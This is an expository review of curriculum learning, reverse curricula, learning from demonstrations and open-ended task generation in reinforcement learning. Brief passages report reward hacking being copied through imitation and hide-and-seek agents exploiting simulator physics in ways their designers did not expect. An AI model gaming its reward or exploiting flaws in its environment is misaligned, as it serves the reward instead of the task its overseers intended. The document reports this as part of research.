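### Choosing tasks by learning progress

Matiisen and colleagues instead select tasks by how fast the agent's score is changing. One version of their program fits a straight line to the agent's last few scores on each task over time and uses its slope to estimate learning progress. The program keeps a running average of the slopes for each task and usually picks the task whose average is furthest from zero, but it sometimes picks at random so that it doesn't neglect the others.

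At first the program has no data on the agent's progress, so it samples all tasks equally. Once the agent starts to improve on the easiest task, that task gets more practice. When the score on that task levels off, its slope falls toward zero and practice shifts to whichever task the agent has begun to improve on. The program ignores the sign of the average, so an old task also gets more practice if the agent starts to forget it and its score falls.

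In the Minecraft maze, this program did about as well as the hand-designed schedule, and agents learned about ten times faster than with an even mix of the five tasks. Each result comes from only three runs.

A coin-flip task is less of a problem here because its average score doesn't change over time, but chance variation can still look like progress. With 20 attempts in each of two batches, the success rates on a coin flip typically differ by about 16 percentage points, which can easily exceed the real progress on a hard task. Averaging over more attempts reduces this noise but delays the response to real progress.

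*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two further errors, with the example of a task A that prepares the agent for a harder task B. At the start, the agent scores zero on both, so the program measures no progress on either and wastes half of the practice on B. With more tasks, the waste grows. Later, when the agent has almost mastered A, small changes in its score still register as progress while its score on B stays at zero, so the program keeps choosing A when the agent should move on. The paper's solution is to track how fully the agent has mastered each task, but this requires the trainer to know which tasks prepare the agent for which others.

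*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) selects tasks by both learning progress and success rate. It measures learning progress as the difference between a fast and a slow running average of the success rate on each task. This excludes tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds but never improves. Among the tasks that show progress, it favors those with low success rates.

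Success rates and learning progress don't measure whether a task helps with the final one. For example, the agent succeeds at an intermediate rate on the altered fourteen-choice lock and improves quickly, so both methods would select that task. Matiisen and colleagues aim for the highest total score over all tasks, because the score on the final task is zero at first and gives the program no guidance. They assume that the final task contains the elements of all the earlier ones.

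### How much a curriculum can save in theory

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* that a suitable sequence of tasks can replace an exponential bound on training time with a polynomial one. Their result applies to policies stored as a table and trained with a bonus for acting randomly. The tasks share an environment and differ only in their rewards. The agent starts with a nearly optimal policy for the first task, which may be trivial, such as reaching a goal next to the starting point. For each new task, training continues from the previous policy and begins some episodes in states that this policy visits.

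The proof needs neighboring tasks to be very similar, with a distance between them on the order of 1/S² or less. If two tasks are a distance Δ apart, the best policy for the first falls short of the best return on the second by at most

2LΔ/(1 − γ)²,

where L limits how quickly rewards change from task to task and γ is the discount factor. With small enough steps, the agent is therefore nearly optimal on each new task before it has practiced it. This is a much stronger requirement than occasional success.

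For an arbitrary starting policy, an earlier analysis by other researchers gave a bound on the number of updates that grows like S^(2S³), where S is the number of states. With ten states, this is 10^2000. With a curriculum of K tasks, the bound grows like K × S updates, each using a number of samples that grows like S³. The older bound is an upper limit on the updates direct training needs, so the actual saving may be far smaller. The curriculum may also need many tasks. If each step covers a distance of about 1/S², crossing a fixed distance takes about S² tasks.

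The experiments used much larger steps than that. In a grid of 144 squares, S² is about 20,700, but Li and colleagues used only 17 goals between the start and the far end. They moved to the next goal when the agent reached the current one more than half the time. In the harder version of this task, agents given a small bonus for randomness completed the whole sequence when some episodes began where the previous policy led, and about 86% of it when none did. With a larger bonus, neither kind of agent got much past halfway.

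Li and colleagues also varied the spacing between goals for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. When training favored recent experience, the robot got 82% of the way along the path of goals with 24 steps but only 38% with 12, so overlap mattered a great deal. In the basic setup, which weighted all experience equally, it got about 40% of the way with either spacing, so something else limited the robot there.

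### Learning hidden bits from easier examples

For parity functions, researchers have proved that training is fast with a curriculum and slow without one. These results concern supervised learning, in which the learner sees the correct answer for each example. The input is a string of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The learner must work out which k bits are multiplied. With d = 100 and k = 5, there are about 75 million possible sets of bits.

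When the inputs are random, a guess that includes four of the five relevant bits predicts the answer no better than one that includes none, just as nine correct choices on a ten-choice lock earn no reward.

Inputs that consist mostly of +1s make the problem easier. Suppose each bit has a 1% chance of being −1. If one of the five relevant bits is −1, the other four are probably all +1, so the answer is −1 about 96% of the time, compared with only about 5% when an irrelevant bit is −1. The learner can therefore identify the relevant bits one by one.

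Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, train a two-layer network first on such easy inputs and then on random ones. For even k, they prove that the computation required is at most a fixed power of d, however large k is. For gradient methods of limited precision that train only on random inputs, the minimum computation grows roughly like d to a power proportional to k. The second stage is necessary because a network that has seen only easy inputs makes many errors on random ones. However, the trainer must be able to produce labeled examples of any desired kind, so the two methods differ in their data as well as its order.

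Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, isolate the effect of order by giving two learners the same mixture of many random inputs and a few easy ones. If inputs have d bits, a network that sees the easy ones first needs about d training steps. Without that ordering, a network of similar size needs at least about d² steps when fewer than one input in d⁴ is easy. For 100 bits, this is roughly 100 steps against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gain is far from exponential, and with easy inputs this rare, the trainer would have to search about ten billion inputs to find enough of them.

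The proof also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows and that the curriculum trains one layer at a time with a special loss function. The lower bound applies to training with noisy gradients and large batches. Abbe and colleagues also ran experiments with a more ordinary network, training all its layers together. On a five-bit parity, the curriculum saved many steps when easy inputs were rare, but it slowed learning when they made up half the data.

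The curriculum also hardly helped when the target was the average of a two-bit and a six-bit parity. Abbe and colleagues suggest that easy inputs mainly help the network learn the simplest part of such a target. Cornacchia and Mossel construct a harder case, in which the answer depends on one set of bits when the input contains few +1s and on an entirely different set otherwise. They prove that every curriculum with a fixed number of stages fails on some function of this type. As with the altered lock, the network can learn something in the early stages that is correct for those inputs but useless later. Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that a gradual shift from one kind of input to the other might work.

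### Forgetting and habits that block later tasks

An agent that reaches the final task in a sequence may no longer be able to do the earlier ones. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) studied this in language models trained on logic problems. Whether the models went from easy to hard or from hard to easy, they stayed better at the difficulty they had practiced last. The paper therefore attributes gains on hard problems to recency, whereas earlier work had credited prior practice on easy ones. Mixing in earlier problems helped preserve old skills more than it helped the models acquire new ones.

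An earlier task can also prevent an agent from learning a later one, which researchers call negative transfer. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, found a severe case with a simulated robot arm. Agents that started from scratch learned to push an object past a wall with a success rate close to 100%, but agents that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed completely at this task, under both learning algorithms tested. The same agents then did much better on a third task, closing a window, so they had not suffered a general loss of the ability to learn. Four published remedies for such a loss didn't solve the problem either.

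Ahn and colleagues then ran 780 experiments with pairs of tasks, using only tasks that agents could learn from scratch. Negative transfer was common, but its severity depended on the pair, the order and the algorithm. The results confirm that practice on a related-looking task can be worse than no practice. They don't show how often a carefully chosen sequence would fail, because these pairs were not designed as curricula.

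Their remedy is to learn each new task with a freshly initialized network and then copy the resulting behavior into a second network that retains all the tasks. This removes bad habits along with the head start that a curriculum is supposed to provide, so the method can't help with a task the agent can't learn from scratch.

### When random order does as well

In many experiments, the order of tasks makes little difference. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) compared thousands of orderings on standard supervised benchmarks and found that random order did at least as well as easy-to-hard order. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or the data were noisy. Vastola and colleagues offer an explanation. In their model, a curriculum helps only marginally when the learner gets informative feedback on every attempt, as it usually does in supervised learning.

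Sparse reward alone doesn't make order important, however. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with up to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles. Its reinforcement learning runs rewarded only correct, properly formatted final answers. None of the curricula consistently beat random order. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smallest Llama model solved 3% of the longest problems before training, 27% after training in random order and 28% after a curriculum. But from the start, this model could solve 39% to 95% of the problems at each training difficulty level, so it had no low-reward levels to get past. The study also fixed the amount of training and compared final accuracy, so a curriculum may still have made learning faster.

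On another set, the same model began with a 4% success rate on the hardest training problems and reached 94% after training on the set in random order. The easier problems in the mixture probably helped. The three locks show how this can happen. If each episode uses one of them at random, the agent at first gets reward only from the seven-choice lock. Once it has learned that one, it starts to get reward from the fourteen-choice lock, and then from the final one. This takes about three times as many episodes as a perfect order would, but if the trainer left out the two shorter locks, the agent would almost certainly not learn the final one.

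*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) supports this distinction between order and content. It compares training sets that contain only hard problems with unordered mixtures of all difficulties. Simple examples were enough for the models to learn to reason, and learning failed without them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that its curricula performed better than training on hard examples alone and needed far fewer of them. In one block-stacking task, a curriculum used 3,580 hard examples, compared with 12,800 when training on hard examples alone. But an even, unordered mixture used only 3,200, so these counts don't show that the order reduced the number of hard examples needed.

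Random order wastes training when useful tasks are a small share of the mixture, which is why sampling goals uniformly worked so badly for Florensa and colleagues. Order can also affect how reliably agents learn. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) arranged six segments of the game's first level in different orders. In the original order, which begins with open ground and a single enemy, agents won 94.7% of the time and all ten runs succeeded. Ten random orders averaged 89.0%, and the reversed order greatly delayed learning. However, one random order reached 95.2% with the easy opening segment placed last. Swapping two neighboring segments in that order lowered the win rate to 64.5%, partly because one of the five runs failed outright.

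Some learners create their own curriculum while the task stays the same. In Vastola and colleagues' model, the target's position can depend on what the agent observes, so the agent must learn this relationship as well as the target's average position. While the agent is still far off, training first pushes its responses to the observations further from the correct ones. This scatters its actions more widely, so they hit the target more often. The scatter shrinks again as the agent's average action improves. If the observations vary enough, learning time grows with the cube of the starting distance instead of exponentially.

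## Starting near success and learning from demonstrations

A curriculum requires easier versions of a task, which a trainer may not have. Keeping the task the same and changing where the agent starts is often simpler. An agent that starts one move from the goal will often reach it by chance. Once it has learned that move, it can start two moves away, and so on back to the task's usual starting point.

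### Growing outward from the goal

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. The trainer supplies a single state in which the task is complete, such as a key in its final position in a keyhole. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The program resets the simulator to one of its current starting states (at first, the goal itself) and takes 50 random actions. It repeats this until it has collected 10,000 states, and picks 200 of them as new starts.
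2. It adds 100 starts from earlier rounds.
3. The agent practices from these starts and earns a reward only for reaching the goal.
4. As in the same group's method for choosing goals, the program keeps the starts from which the agent succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. The next round's random walks begin there.

The program finds new starting states by taking random actions, so the robot can physically be in every state it finds. Making small random changes to the robot's joint angles instead could put its arm inside another object.

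In one test, a simulated arm had to slide a ring down a tight-fitting peg. In another, it had to insert a key, turn it, push it forward and turn it back. Agents that trained from starts spread evenly over the whole area reached the goal from about 10% of starts in the ring task and 2% in the key task. In nearly all of those starts, the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. With the reverse curriculum, agents learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. Adding a reward for getting closer to the goal made little difference in the ring task and made performance considerably worse in the key task. Distance is a poor guide when much of the task remains. For example, a ring lying beside the foot of the peg is close to its target, but the arm has to lift it away to get it on.

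### One choice at a time

The ten-choice lock shows how many attempts this can save. Suppose the agent starts with nine choices already set correctly and needs only one success to learn a choice. It needs two attempts on average to guess the tenth. It then starts with eight choices set, guesses the ninth and makes the tenth as it has learned to, which again takes about two attempts. All ten stages together take about 20 attempts.

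| Choices | Average attempts until the first success from the beginning | Average attempts when working back from the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 80 |

If each choice took fifty successes to learn, the numbers in the last column would be larger, but doubling the lock's length would still only double them.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) analyzes the same structure as a walk along a cliff where every wrong step is a fall. It concludes that training time grows with the square of the walk's length, and the paper's experiments match this. An earlier OpenAI post about the same work, also titled *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), says that training time grows linearly. On the lock, the number of attempts grows linearly, but later attempts are longer,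 so the total number of individual choices grows roughly with the square, from 110 for a lock with ten choices to 420 for one with twenty.

These figures assume that the agent rarely makes mistakes on the part it has already learned. If it gets each learned choice right 99% of the time, it succeeds in 46% of attempts at the last stage of a ten-choice lock, but only about once in 46,000 attempts at the last stage of a 1,000-choice lock.

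Moving the starting point backward from success avoids the problem seen with the altered fourteen-choice lock, where practice on one task taught a habit that failed on the next. The reward stays the same throughout, and each new start leads into states the agent has already mastered.

Starting near success can work even when the steps toward the goal are penalized. In the lock that penalizes correct steps, an agent that starts one step from the end gets 4.9 for the correct step (5 minus one penalty of 0.1) and nothing for the dead end. From every earlier start, the correct step is still worth at least 4, as long as the agent has mastered the later steps. By the time the agent starts from the beginning, it is reliable enough that the original rewards favor continuing, so it keeps the skill when training no longer uses the special starts.

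### When the trainer can't choose the start

All of this assumes that the trainer can put the environment into any chosen state. The trainer can do this easily in a simulator, by restoring a saved state, and with a language model, by giving it the first part of a solution. With a physical robot, someone or something has to put the objects back in place.

Florensa and colleagues also assume that random actions can lead from the goal to all the starting states and back. This rules out tasks with irreversible steps, such as making an omelet, because a random walk that begins with the finished omelet never reaches a state with whole eggs.

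Random walks can also fail to get far from the goal. Srinivasan, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2019), in *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations*, tried them in a grid world where an agent follows written instructions. On one level, 34% of walks that started one step from the goal ran into it, which made those walks useless as a source of new starting states. They instead took starting states from 1,000 recorded solutions, beginning with the last step of each. Agents then learned three locked-door levels that ordinary training could not solve. However, the method slowed learning on most of the simplest levels, and it failed on a large level, with recordings of up to 209 steps, that ordinary training solved.

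Even when random walks spread out, they may do so unevenly. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, trained an arm to grasp an object and found that its successful starting positions clustered on one side. Because new starting positions come from old ones, an early bias like this can reinforce itself. The agent then never learns the neglected positions or takes very long to reach them.

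### Montezuma's Revenge

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders, swing on a rope and jump over a skull before reaching the first key. According to Salimans and Chen, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one demonstration worth 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. The agent began training from a point near the end of the recording. Whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched or beat the demonstrator's score on the remaining part, the program moved the starting point back a little. The agent could act differently from the demonstrator as long as it scored as well.

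After two weeks on 128 graphics processors, the agent scored 74,500 from the real beginning of the game, compared with 41,098 for the best earlier method Salimans and Chen list. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and took advantage of a key that reappears after a while, which they hadn't known about. But when the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. Some training runs failed altogether, and the method didn't work on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. One difficulty was that the agent needed enough randomness in its play to keep discovering things, but not so much that it couldn't get through the whole game without a mistake.

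Go-Explore, a method from Uber AI, generates its own demonstrations. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that earlier agents failed at exploration because they forgot promising places or could not get back to them. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, treating screens that look alike at low resolution as the same situation. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the simulator to that point and takes up to 100 random actions. It then archives any new situations, along with the best sequence of actions that led to each. The highest-scoring sequences then serve as demonstrations for Salimans and Chen's backward method, which trains a policy that can cope with randomness.

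When the game randomly repeated some of their actions, the resulting agents averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier result under those conditions. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined situations by the agent's room, position, level and keys instead of by how the screen looked, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of 1.2 million.

After Go-Explore was first announced, Irpan (2018) objected that its search depended on a deterministic game or on resets to arbitrary states, and that its scores came from an easier version of the game than the scores they were compared with. The later paper tested the agents under the harder conditions and introduced a version that learns to return to archived situations by playing. This version averaged 97,728 points using the same knowledge of rooms and keys, so the approach doesn't depend entirely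 on resets, though they helped a great deal.

The archive helps only if progress is visible, as it is in Montezuma's Revenge, where a new room looks different from an old one. On the ten-choice lock, every wrong combination would look as new as the right one, so Go-Explore would have to work through them.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm without demonstrations or a schedule. Training started the arm equally often in four kinds of situation: away from the object, touching or nearly touching it, holding it, and with the object close to its goal. With many simulations running in parallel, the arm learned long tasks such as picking up a table leg and screwing it into place. The reward also favored moving the gripper toward the object and the object toward the goal, so it was not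 purely sparse.

An even mix of starting points is less efficient than a perfect order, but it can be good enough. On the ten-choice lock, it would take at most about 200 attempts on average instead of 20. But Salimans and Chen found it vital to move the starting point gradually. Their demonstration lasted 15 minutes, so most starts in an even mix would probably have been far from anything the agent had mastered.

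### Imitation before reinforcement

An agent can also learn by copying demonstrations. In behavioral cloning, it is trained with supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. This doesn't require resets, and the copy doesn't have to be good. If imitation raises the accuracy of each choice on the twenty-choice lock from 50% to 80%, the lock opens about once in 87 attempts instead of once in a million, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve the agent further.

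*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) tested combinations of these methods on a simulated block-stacking arm, using 100 demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. The main method trains on the agent's own attempts and the demonstrations at the same time, with a penalty for departing from the demonstrated actions. One variant also starts some episodes partway through a demonstration. The sparse reward requires every block to be in place, while the stepwise reward counts how many blocks are in place. The table gives success rates, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

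| Task | Imitation only | Reinforcement only | Imitation, then reinforcement | Both together | Both, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks, sparse | 65% | 0% | 65% | 99% | 97% |
| 3 blocks, sparse | 1% | 0% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 4 blocks, sparse | – | – | – | 1% | 54% |
| 4 blocks, stepwise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 73% |
| 6 blocks, stepwise | – | – | – | 4% | 32% |

Resets hurt on short stacks and helped on the hardest ones, although the six-block figures come from a single run per method.

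Surprisingly, imitation followed by reinforcement did no better than imitation alone, even with two blocks, where the agent began reinforcement with a 65% success rate. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy using a second network, the critic, which estimates how good each action is. Imitation had trained the policy but not the critic, so the first updates relied on meaningless estimates and destroyed the copied skill almost at once.

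The penalty for departing from the demonstrations also kept the agent from getting stuck at a local optimum. Without it, agents on the four-block task with stepwise reward added one block and stopped, because placing another risked knocking down the tower and losing the reward they already had.

OpenAI applied imitation on a much larger scale to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials to build better and better tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave an agent ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than twenty minutes. The agent used a simulated mouse and keyboard, so even collecting one log meant holding down the attack button for 60 consecutive actions. It received a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe.

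These intermediate rewards barely helped an agent that started from scratch. It never learned to reliably collect logs, normally the first item. Baker and colleagues therefore trained a model on about 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so a separate network, trained on about 2,000 hours of recorded play, inferred them.

With reinforcement learning from this pretrained model, the agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but never to smelt iron. Baker and colleagues think the model was too unlikely to try smelting, even with the materials in hand. They then trained the model to imitate videos of the early game before starting reinforcement learning. By itself, this extra stage only made existing behaviors more frequent. But after reinforcement learning, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds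 in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

Like the stacking robot, the agent had to keep its copied skills until they became useful, so training penalized it for moving away from the pretrained model. Without the penalty, progress stalled after 100,000 episodes, probably because the agent lost skills it would need later, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while it was still learning to chop wood.

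### What else a demonstration teaches

An imitator also picks up the demonstrator's way of doing the task, including any mistakes. If the recordings contain reward hacking, imitation makes the agent more likely to reward hack. Yin and colleagues trained an arm without demonstrations to put a drawer into a cabinet, and it repeatedly flipped the drawer and then pushed it in. A person recording a demonstration would more likely have grasped the drawer, and an agent that copied the recording might never have tried anything else.

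Reinforcement learning can correct a fault copied from demonstrations if the agent sometimes behaves differently and earns more reward when it does. Nair and colleagues note that a constant penalty for departing from the demonstrations keeps the agent from improving much on them, so they apply the penalty only where the critic scores the demonstrator's action above the agent's own. In a task that involved sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, but the agent learned to do much better than one trained by imitation alone.

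Larger robot models show a similar benefit. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites success rates of about 94% in familiar situations and 75% in unfamiliar ones after reinforcement learning, compared with 78% and 55% after imitation alone. Repeating the training for the paper produced a stronger imitation model, but that model still performed clearly worse than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

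Some faults, however, don't affect the reward. A robot that has copied a person's unnecessary movements gets the same reward for a slow success as for a quick one. Group-relative training also stalls once nearly all attempts succeed, so *PolicyTrim* (2026) adds a separate reward for using fewer steps. Florensa and colleagues encouraged speed more simply, with a discount factor.

Reinforcement can also entrench a method learned from demonstrations. Suppose a robot arm has learned from demonstrations to grasp a drawer in 99% of its attempts and push it in the other 1%. Grasping succeeds 80% of the time. Pushing succeeds only 30% of the time because the arm hasn't practiced it, although with practice it would always work. Training reinforces the method that currently earns more reward, so pushing becomes even rarer while the arm gets better at grasping, which widens the gap. The demonstrations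 have left the arm at a local optimum, separated from the better method by a region of low reward. A penalty for departing from the pretrained model, like the one used in Minecraft, can add to this problem because it preserves bad habits as well as useful skills.

An agent can't improve an action that it never takes. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, show that imitation can produce a policy that never takes some of the demonstrator's actions. Suppose a demonstrator takes a certain action 5% of the time in some situation, and the recordings include that situation ten times. There is a 60% chance that the recordings never show the action there. If they don't, a policy that copies the recorded frequencies will never take it in that situation. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some environments no amount of further experience with the cloned policy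 is enough to find a nearly optimal one.

The proof concerns policies stored as a table, whereas a neural network rarely assigns an action a probability of exactly zero. But a very small probability has much the same effect in a limited training run, as the Minecraft agent's failure to smelt iron suggests. The problem is worst in situations with only a few recordings, because where there are none, the cloned policy in the proof acts at random and so tries every action.

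Wagenmaker and colleagues address this problem by making the imitator more random where the data leave the demonstrator's behavior uncertain, and having it copy closely where the data are plentiful. In their theoretical analysis, the resulting policy covers all the demonstrator's actions and performs no worse than ordinary imitation before reinforcement learning begins. In experiments on simulated and real robots, reinforcement learning then improved this policy faster and further than it improved an ordinary imitator.

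## When varied environments create unplanned stepping stones

A trainer who builds a curriculum or records a demonstration has some idea of the route to the goal. A learner that faces many different tasks may find a route that nobody planned, because a skill that earns reward on one task can be part of a skill that another task requires. The most detailed evidence comes from simulated evolution, where researchers can trace every step of a lineage. Two projects with learning agents show similar effects.

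### A complex function built from simpler ones

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, with occasional random errors, and compete for processing time. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could only copy itself. A program ran faster, and so left more descendants, if it also performed logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. Performing it multiplied a program's energy supply by 32, but an output with even one wrong bit earned no reward.

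Eight simpler functions earned multipliers between 2 and 16. Lenski and colleagues varied which of them counted.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried an average of 21.5 million different programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the first row. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could be assembled.

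In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, a single mutation completed EQU after 110 earlier steps. Disabling any one of 35 of the resulting program's 60 instructions destroyed EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. But populations reached EQU by many different routes, and no particular simpler function was necessary. Each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of the first EQU program in at least one population.

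Some of the steps were harmful when they occurred. Of the 111 steps up to and including EQU, 45 raised the program's fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The last step before EQU was one of the most harmful. It destroyed the program's ability to perform one of the simplest functions and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two copies of the resulting program ever existed, but a further mutation in one of them produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared too. Five of the 23 successful populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in three of them EQU depended on it.

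A population can cross a narrow valley like this because it contains thousands of programs, and only one of them has to survive long enough to mutate again. A policy-gradient learner usually has a single policy that follows the slope, so it is less likely to get across.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a complex function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly that. The reply is fair, but the experiment was only partly unplanned. The researchers chose functions that programs can all build from the same basic operation and set larger rewards for harder ones, though they did not plan the steps by which programs would reach the complex function.

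### Changing goals that share parts

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, changed the goal while simulated populations were evolving. The populations often reached a goal much sooner when it alternated with related goals than when it stayed fixed, even though they had to keep adapting to something new.

*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009), a later paper from the same group, describes an example with four-input logic circuits in which the goal switched every 20 generations. Under one goal, the circuit should output "true" if the first two inputs differ from each other and the last two also differ. Under the other, it should output "true" if at least one pair differs. Both goals require a part that compares the inputs in each pair, so a circuit with these parts needs only a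 little rewiring after each switch.

The speedup is the number of generations needed under a fixed goal divided by the number needed when goals change. For logic circuits, it grew roughly as the fixed-goal time to the power of 0.7. If one goal takes 100 times as long as another when goals are fixed, its speedup is about 25 times as large, so it takes only about four times as long when goals change. Harder goals benefited more in the other simulated systems too, with exponents between 0.7 and 1.

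The speedup was greatest when successive goals shared subproblems. Switching between random, unrelated goals rarely helped and usually led to what the 2009 paper calls confusion, in which evolution finds no good solution to any of the goals.

That paper explains the difference with a simple model. In its smallest version, part of the system consists of two adjustable numbers, a and b. One goal requires a + b = 1 and the other requires a − b = 1. Each goal's solutions form a line. There is also a small penalty on large numbers, with weight ε. Under the first goal alone, the system quickly reaches that goal's line and then drifts along it toward the solution with the smallest penalty, a = b = 1/2. The drift takes a time proportional to 1/ε, because the slope along the line is almost flat. If the goals alternate, the direction that is almost flat under one goal is sloped under the other, so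 each switch pulls the system toward the other line, and it soon arrives where the two lines cross, at a = 1 and b = 0.

With more numbers to adjust, the solutions to two random goals generally don't meet. The system then moves around near the place where they come closest, which is a poor solution to both.

The model explains how a second goal supplies a slope, but it is less useful for explaining how evolution finds a difficult solution. Under a fixed goal, the system satisfies the goal as soon as it reaches the line, and only the reduction in cost is slow. Kashtan and colleagues also note that the model lacks the local optima that make fixed goals hard in more complex simulations. The 2007 simulations did contain such optima, and changing goals helped push populations away from them.

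Evolving under one set of goals can also prepare a population for new ones. *Facilitated Variation* (2008) found that organisms evolved under changing goals with shared parts were more likely to produce useful variations, as long as the new goals were related to the old ones. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) suggests that this benefit is hard to predict. The effect of changing environments on a population's ability to adapt differed greatly between fitness landscapes (the relationships between genes and reproductive success), so knowing how the environment changed was not enough to predict the outcome.

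### Skills that move between obstacle courses

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let a program invent the tasks. A simulated two-legged robot has to walk across courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET begins with a flat course and an untrained agent, and then repeats three operations:

1. It makes new courses by randomly altering those that agents can already cross. It keeps new courses that are neither too hard nor too easy for the current agents, and prefers unfamiliar ones.
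2. It trains a separate agent on each course.
3. It regularly tries out agents from other courses, and replaces a course's own agent if one of them does better.

The limit on difficulty enforces the overlap condition for curricula, but no step of the program aims at a particular final course.

In one case, the agent on the flat course had learned to move forward on its knees. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it often stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing agent back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling agent after the same amount of training. A curriculum that only moves from easy to hard would not have produced this improvement, because the agent had to learn to stand on the harder course before it could use that skill on the flat one.

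Wang and colleagues then took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new agents on them directly. A score of 230 counted as success, but the best of five runs scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. The agents had reached a local optimum in which they walked as far as a difficult obstacle and stopped, because falling carried a 100-point penalty.

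A conventional curriculum, which began with flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles toward those of the target course, did better. It often worked for the easiest of three groups of target courses but failed for the two harder groups. Transfer between courses seems to have been essential to POET. About half of POET's attempts to find a better agent for a course succeeded, and when Wang and colleagues turned transfers off, it solved no courses in the hardest group.

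The comparison with the curriculum favors POET in two ways. The target courses were all ones POET had already solved, so the test left out any it had failed to reach. The curriculum also got only as much training as POET had used on the chain of courses and transfers leading to each target, which excludes POET's training on branches that didn't lead to that target. The results show that unplanned routes can reach courses that a direct route misses, but not that POET is better for a target picked in advance. Wang and colleagues say that POET cannot guarantee reaching such a target.

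### Opponents that create new tasks

In competitive games, each side's progress changes the task for the other. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned 1 point at each moment when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned points for using objects, but the agents still developed six strategies in turn.

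| Episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
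| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Seekers have little use for a ramp until there is a fort to climb into, so the hiders' success in building forts created the reward for learning to use ramps.

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. In the fifth, which they call box surfing, an agent stands on a box, holds on to it and makes it move. This works because the simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they aren't touching the ground. OpenAI wrote in a post about the project that its researchers hadn't known the environment supported some of these strategies. According to Packt Hub, hiders also exploited the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

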